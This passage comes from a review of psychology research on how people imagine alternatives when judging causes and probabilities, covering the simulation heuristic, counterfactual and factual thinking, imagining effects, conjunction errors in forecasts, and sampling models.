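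Wells and Gavanski (1989), in *Mental simulation of causality*, made the link more explicit. They proposed that people judge an event's causal role by imagining alternatives to it. Researchers in this tradition often varied how easily readers could mentally undo an outcome and checked whether their causal judgments changed. For instance, a researcher could tell some readers of the Jones story that roadworks had closed his usual route, and see whether those readers considered his choice of road less of a cause.

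Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, objected that researchers often assume in such experiments that counterfactual thinking produced the change. He knew of no study showing that people deliberately imagine alternatives to test a causal hypothesis.

The strongest evidence for separating what people undo from what they call the cause comes from three studies by Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*. One used a story about a car accident, and participants tended to undo the behaviour of the person whose perspective they had taken, as the focus rule predicts. Across the studies, however, participants' "if only" thoughts matched their views about how someone could have prevented the outcome much better than their views about what caused it. Thoughts about prevention centred on things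 someone could control, while thoughts about causes centred on things that covary with the outcome, meaning the outcome is more common when they are present. In the third study, making the outcome easier or harder to undo affected people's counterfactual thoughts but had no reliable effect on what they called the cause.

This fits the Jones data well. Intoxicated drivers who speed into junctions crash far more often than sober, careful ones, whereas people who take the scenic road presumably crash about as often as anyone else. So the driver is the obvious cause. But Jones's family had no control over the driver, and a student looking for a way to save Jones would naturally turn to Jones's own choices.

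Mandel's 2003 experiments tested whether counterfactual thinking affects causal judgment. He asked 192 students to recall a conflict with someone. Some then thought about what they or the other person could have done differently, and others about what that person had actually done to bring the conflict about. All rated how far the person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it. Overall, the two ways of thinking led to similar ratings. But among the 69 students whose conflict had begun within the past month, those who thought about what had actually happened gave higher ratings. In a second experiment with 96 students, he added a group with no instructions about what to think, and again found no reliable difference between counterfactual and factual thinking.

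These results are evidence against the idea that counterfactual thoughts have a special influence on causal judgment, but weaker evidence against the causal test itself. Mandel argues that "if only I hadn't left late, I would have avoided the accident" and "because I left late, I had the accident" mean roughly the same thing. If so, a student who thinks about what she did wrong may already have the alternative in mind, in which case prompting her to imagine it would add little.

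In *Judgment Dissociation Theory*, also from 2003, Mandel suggested that people look for causes among things sufficient to produce what actually happened. A truck charging into the junction as Jones crossed was enough to kill him, but taking the shore road was not, since he could have driven it safely on any other day.

Gerstenberg and colleagues accept that the two judgments can differ, but argue that people still need counterfactuals to make causal judgments, including judgments about whether something was sufficient. Their counterfactual simulation model makes the causal test a matter of degree. Suppose a white billiard ball hits a black ball, which rolls into a pocket. A person who isn't sure where the black ball was heading can imagine several paths it might have taken without the collision. If it misses the pocket on 90% of them, the white ball very probably made the difference. The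 model also includes whether the white ball changed how the outcome came about. This helps with cases like Billy and Suzy, where the bottle would still have broken without Billy's stone, but in a slightly different way.

In a preliminary study, causal judgments about collisions closely followed judgments about what would have happened otherwise. The first main experiment tested this more directly by showing participants pairs of collisions in which the actual events were identical but the outcome without the collision would have been different. Their causal judgments differed greatly, which is hard to explain if people consider only what actually happened. In a second experiment, with several possible causes, the model predicted judgments better than an alternative model based only on features of the actual events. Gerstenberg has since extended the model to omissions, to objects that hold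 other objects up, and to responsibility when one person helps or hinders another.

The collision experiments support Kahneman and Tversky's causal test better than anything in their own study. But they asked people about particular collisions with few possible causes, whereas the Jones story offers a road, a departure time, a habit of braking and a drugged driver. The experiments show that people apply the test to a possible cause, but they don't explain how people choose which cause to test. Mandel and Lehman's evidence that people look for covariation still applies to that choice. In *When Possibility Informs Reality*, Mandel and Spellman suggest one way to connect the causal test with covariation. Imagining alternatives may change how likely people think those alternatives were, and so change their beliefs about whether a possible cause and its effect go together.

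## Scenarios: how ease of imagining becomes a judgment of probability

Kahneman and Tversky also drew on the preference for downhill changes to explain how people judge the future. In their oilfields example, a person judges whether the United States will intervene in Saudi Arabia within a decade by looking for a scenario that leads from the present to the intervention.

Someone judging in 1981 how likely American intervention in Saudi Arabia was might start with the country as it was and imagine that army officers overthrow the king, the new government stops selling oil to the West, prices soar, and an American president sends in troops. Intervention seems fairly likely if each event seems to follow naturally from the last, and unlikely if the story needs a rare event or a strange coincidence. The person judges the probability by how good the story is, without working out how often events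 would take this path or looking for other paths.

### What makes a scenario good

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that a good scenario runs mostly downhill, with no significant uphill step. They also thought its plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links, though they based this only on "informal observations".

Judging a scenario by its weakest link would lead to mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one scenario has two independent steps, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Another scenario has eight independent steps, each with a probability of 0.9, so its overall probability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The longer scenario is less likely, but it would seem more plausible because its weakest link is stronger (0.9 against 0.6).

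Extra steps can even make an outcome seem more likely. Kahneman and Tversky thought a scenario is especially satisfying when the route to the outcome isn't obvious at first. A person who can't see why American troops would land in Saudi Arabia may find the idea reasonable after hearing about the coup and the embargo.

No scenario can include everything. Kahneman and Tversky guessed that people spell out a scenario's "joints", the events that are hard to predict from what came before and that change what is normal afterwards. The coup is a joint because it might easily not have happened, and because an embargo that would have been strange under the king is unsurprising under the officers. This is in slight tension with the rule against uphill steps, since a joint has to be less predictable than the events around it but not so unlikely that it makes the scenario implausible.

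Adding a joint also raises the problem from the civil war example of how much else in the model to change, which can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the Saudi army is secretly divided. The chance of civil war is 30% if the army is divided and 1% if it is united. If war breaks out, the chance of American intervention is 60% with a divided army and 20% with a united one.

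Someone who adds the war and changes nothing else still thinks the army is probably united, and puts the chance of intervention at 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. Someone who also treats the war as evidence about the army raises the probability that the army is divided from 10% to about 77%, and the chance of intervention to about 51%.

### The errors that Kahneman and Tversky predicted

Kahneman and Tversky reported no probability judgments to support this account. They wrote that "research is lacking in this area" and offered two hypotheses about the errors that scenarios would cause.

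Kahneman and Tversky expected people to favour outcomes that come about through dramatic turning points, such as a coup, and to underestimate the likelihood of outcomes produced by slow change. For example, the United States could take over the defence of the oilfields by sending a few more advisers every year, but no single event on that path stands out enough to make a story.

Kahneman and Tversky also expected people to judge outcomes with one plausible scenario more probable than outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose one outcome requires five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8. Its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Another outcome could happen by any of a hundred independent routes, each with a probability of 0.01. The probability that at least one of them occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The second outcome is nearly twice as likely, but each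 scenario for it sounds far-fetched.

The history of the Saudi oilfields illustrates the problem. In August 1990 the United States began sending a large force to defend Saudi Arabia because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. This may or may not be the intervention Kahneman and Tversky had in mind. But someone constructing a scenario in 1981 would probably not have imagined it happening this way, because Saudi Arabia was then supporting Iraq in its war against Iran.

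Kahneman and Tversky thought that the bias against events that can happen in many unlikely ways would be especially harmful in planning. A plan is a chain of steps that will each probably work, so it makes a good scenario for success. Failure can come from any of many surprises, each of which the planner can reasonably dismiss. If a project could fail in 200 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real failures often share a cause, such as a lack of money, which makes a project more likely to avoid them all. With these numbers, though, the average number of failures would still be two.

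Tversky and Kahneman had already made much of this argument about planning in their 1974 article, citing Maya Bar-Hillel's experiment on bets about coloured marbles. Most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred the 50% bet to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%).

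We would expect these choices if people judged a chain by its links and neglected the many ways of succeeding at least once. But in 1974 Tversky and Kahneman explained them by anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw and don't adjust it enough. That explanation doesn't involve a story or a mental simulation, so the bets don't show that scenarios cause the error.

### Does imagining an event make it seem more likely?

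There was already some evidence that imagining an event affects its judged probability. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record, which is odd because the record is closer to what they had imagined.

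Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the event they imagined. Earlier studies had suggested that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people find causes for it. The students who gave explanations made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it, and Carroll concluded that ease of imagining could account for the effect. But the groups were fairly small, and students who only imagined Carter winning may have thought of reasons for it anyway.

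Imagining also affects what people expect for themselves. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

None of these results shows that ease is responsible. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, argued that people who imagine or explain something temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true will increase their confidence in it, however easy it is to picture.

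A better test of ease is to ask people to imagine something difficult. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked some students to imagine having an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches, and others to imagine having it with ones that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, and trying to imagine the difficult ones made it seem less likely.

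This is the best evidence that difficulty matters, because both groups imagined catching the disease but only one came to think it more likely. The two sets of symptoms also differ in content, but comparing the students with others who only read about the same symptoms helps control for this. A remaining problem is that a student who tries to imagine an inflamed liver may realise she has never felt anything like it, and take that as evidence that she won't catch the disease.

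A later experiment with undergraduates found the effect again for the invented disease. For AIDS, it made no significant difference whether the symptoms were easy or hard to imagine. Men felt more vulnerable to AIDS after imagining the symptoms than after reading about them, whereas women felt more vulnerable after reading. Ease of imagining may matter less when people already know something about a disease.

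An experiment on chlamydia came closer to what Kahneman and Tversky had described, because some participants constructed a scenario themselves. Those who wrote their own account of how they might become infected thought themselves more susceptible, but those who read a ready-made scenario did not. The ease of imagining an infection seemed to explain this effect. But people who write their own scenarios can draw on risks they have actually taken, and the overall effect fell just short of significance when the analysis controlled for whether participants had had unsafe sex.

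Imagining an outcome seems to change people's expectations more for some outcomes than others. Sparks, Harris and Raats (2003), in *Imagining and explaining hypothetical scenarios*, ran two postal experiments, with 334 and 328 people. Imagining and explaining a scenario changed people's expectations of eating less fat more than their expectations of getting heart disease. People can decide to eat less fat, so imagining it may have helped them plan it. The same could be true of the homeowners who subscribed to cable television. In such cases, the higher estimate may be a sensible response to a new intention.

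Research on recall has gone further in separating ease from content. In experiments by Schwarz and colleagues (1991), people who struggled to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who easily recalled six. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined many such studies and found that the feeling of ease accounted for between a third and a half of the effect. If the same is true of simulation, ease only partly explains judgments of probability.

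Difficulty can also be good evidence that an event is unlikely. People who struggle to remember a romantic success may have had very few, which is a good reason to expect few in future. Abdulla and Woods (2025), in *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, tried to allow for this using participants' ages and self-rated value as a partner. Their three experiments still suggested that difficulty in recalling successes lowers expectations. A similar problem arises with scenarios, because people may find an event hard to imagine when they know of real obstacles to it.

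### Adding a cause to a forecast

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested whether a more detailed scenario can seem more probable than a less detailed one. They asked some people to judge the probability of an outcome in the following year, and asked others to judge the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The combination can't be more probable than the outcome alone, because every case of the combination is also a case of the outcome. In the study, 245 Canadian students judged a flood, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, judged two other events.

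| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate for outcome alone | Average estimate with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

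The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. All three differences were statistically significant.

The weakest-link idea can explain this pattern if the links are steps in a story. Suppose the chance of a Russian invasion is 5%, and an invasion would lead to a break in relations 40% of the time. The chance of both is 2%, and the chance of a break for any reason might be 3%. Someone who judges the story by its weakest step would put its probability at 5%, which is higher than the 3% chance of a break for any reason.

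Tversky and Kahneman explained this slightly differently. They thought people naturally consider how likely the effect is once the cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the cause and effect together.

The results also suggest that an unexpected route is especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the effect was weaker for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a rise in prices. In another problem, 171 students ranked the probability of possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", half ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% when it said only that he had killed an employee. Adding the motive makes the event less probable, because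 it rules out revenge and self-defence, but it gives readers a reason they might not have thought of.

Tversky and Kahneman didn't measure how easily anyone could imagine these events. An added cause gives the reader new information as well as an easier way to imagine the outcome. An analyst who had not considered an invasion of Poland could reasonably raise her estimate of a break in relations after reading about one. Since each person saw only one version, the results show that the groups' estimates were inconsistent with each other, but not that any one person held inconsistent beliefs.

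### Simulation as repeated sampling

Some psychologists have since taken the idea of running a mental model many times literally. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, use the example of a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut on a stick. A player can estimate the chance of success by remembering earlier throws or by imagining new ones, some of which hit and some miss. Each imagined throw counts as one sample from the player's mental model.

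In the model, people who imagine n throws, k of which succeed, estimate the probability of success as (k + β)/(n + 2β). They add a small number, β, to both the successes and the failures because the share of successful throws is too extreme an estimate when there are only a few throws. If a player imagines one throw and it hits, that share is 1, which would mean she can't miss. With β = 1, her estimate is 2/3.

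This correction makes individual estimates more accurate on average but leaves them inconsistent with each other. It moves every estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer samples. If people take fewer samples for a complicated event than for a simple one, the complicated event can get the higher estimate. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 5% and a person imagines 20 cases. With β = 1, the average estimate is (1 + 1)/22, or about 9%. If the outcome together with its cause has a probability of 4% and the person imagines only ten cases, the average estimate is (0.4 + 1)/12, or about 12%.

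A sampling model can explain why a combination of events seems more probable than one of its parts without assuming that people judge how good a story is. In two new experiments, the model predicted average judgments better than a rival model in which people estimate probabilities from noisy samples without this correction.

The Istanbul estimates are harder to explain this way. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often English speakers use words for different probabilities. With that value, a forecaster would have to imagine the coming year about 190 times, and never imagine relations breaking down, to reach an estimate as low as 0.14%. This seems unlikely, though the answer scale in Istanbul included several very small percentages, which may have encouraged low answers.

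Sampling and storytelling also predict different judgments of outcomes with many unlikely routes. A person who sampled fairly from a complete model of the hundred 1% routes would see the outcome in about 63 of every 100 runs, and so would have no strong bias against it. A person looking for one good story would not find one. But Zhu and colleagues allow that a question's wording can affect where sampling starts, and so which possibilities come up most often. If people always start from the most familiar route, sampling could produce the same bias as storytelling.

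In *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026) apply repeated simulation to choices that unfold in stages. In their model, a person choosing between two options imagines one possible path for each, compares where the paths end, and adds the difference to a running preference. The person repeats this until the preference for one option is strong enough to choose it. They tested models of this kind on 50 people who each made choices in 40 decision trees. The participants could see every branch and knew that each chance event had even odds, whereas someone thinking about Saudi Arabia in 1981 had to imagine the branches and estimate the odds.
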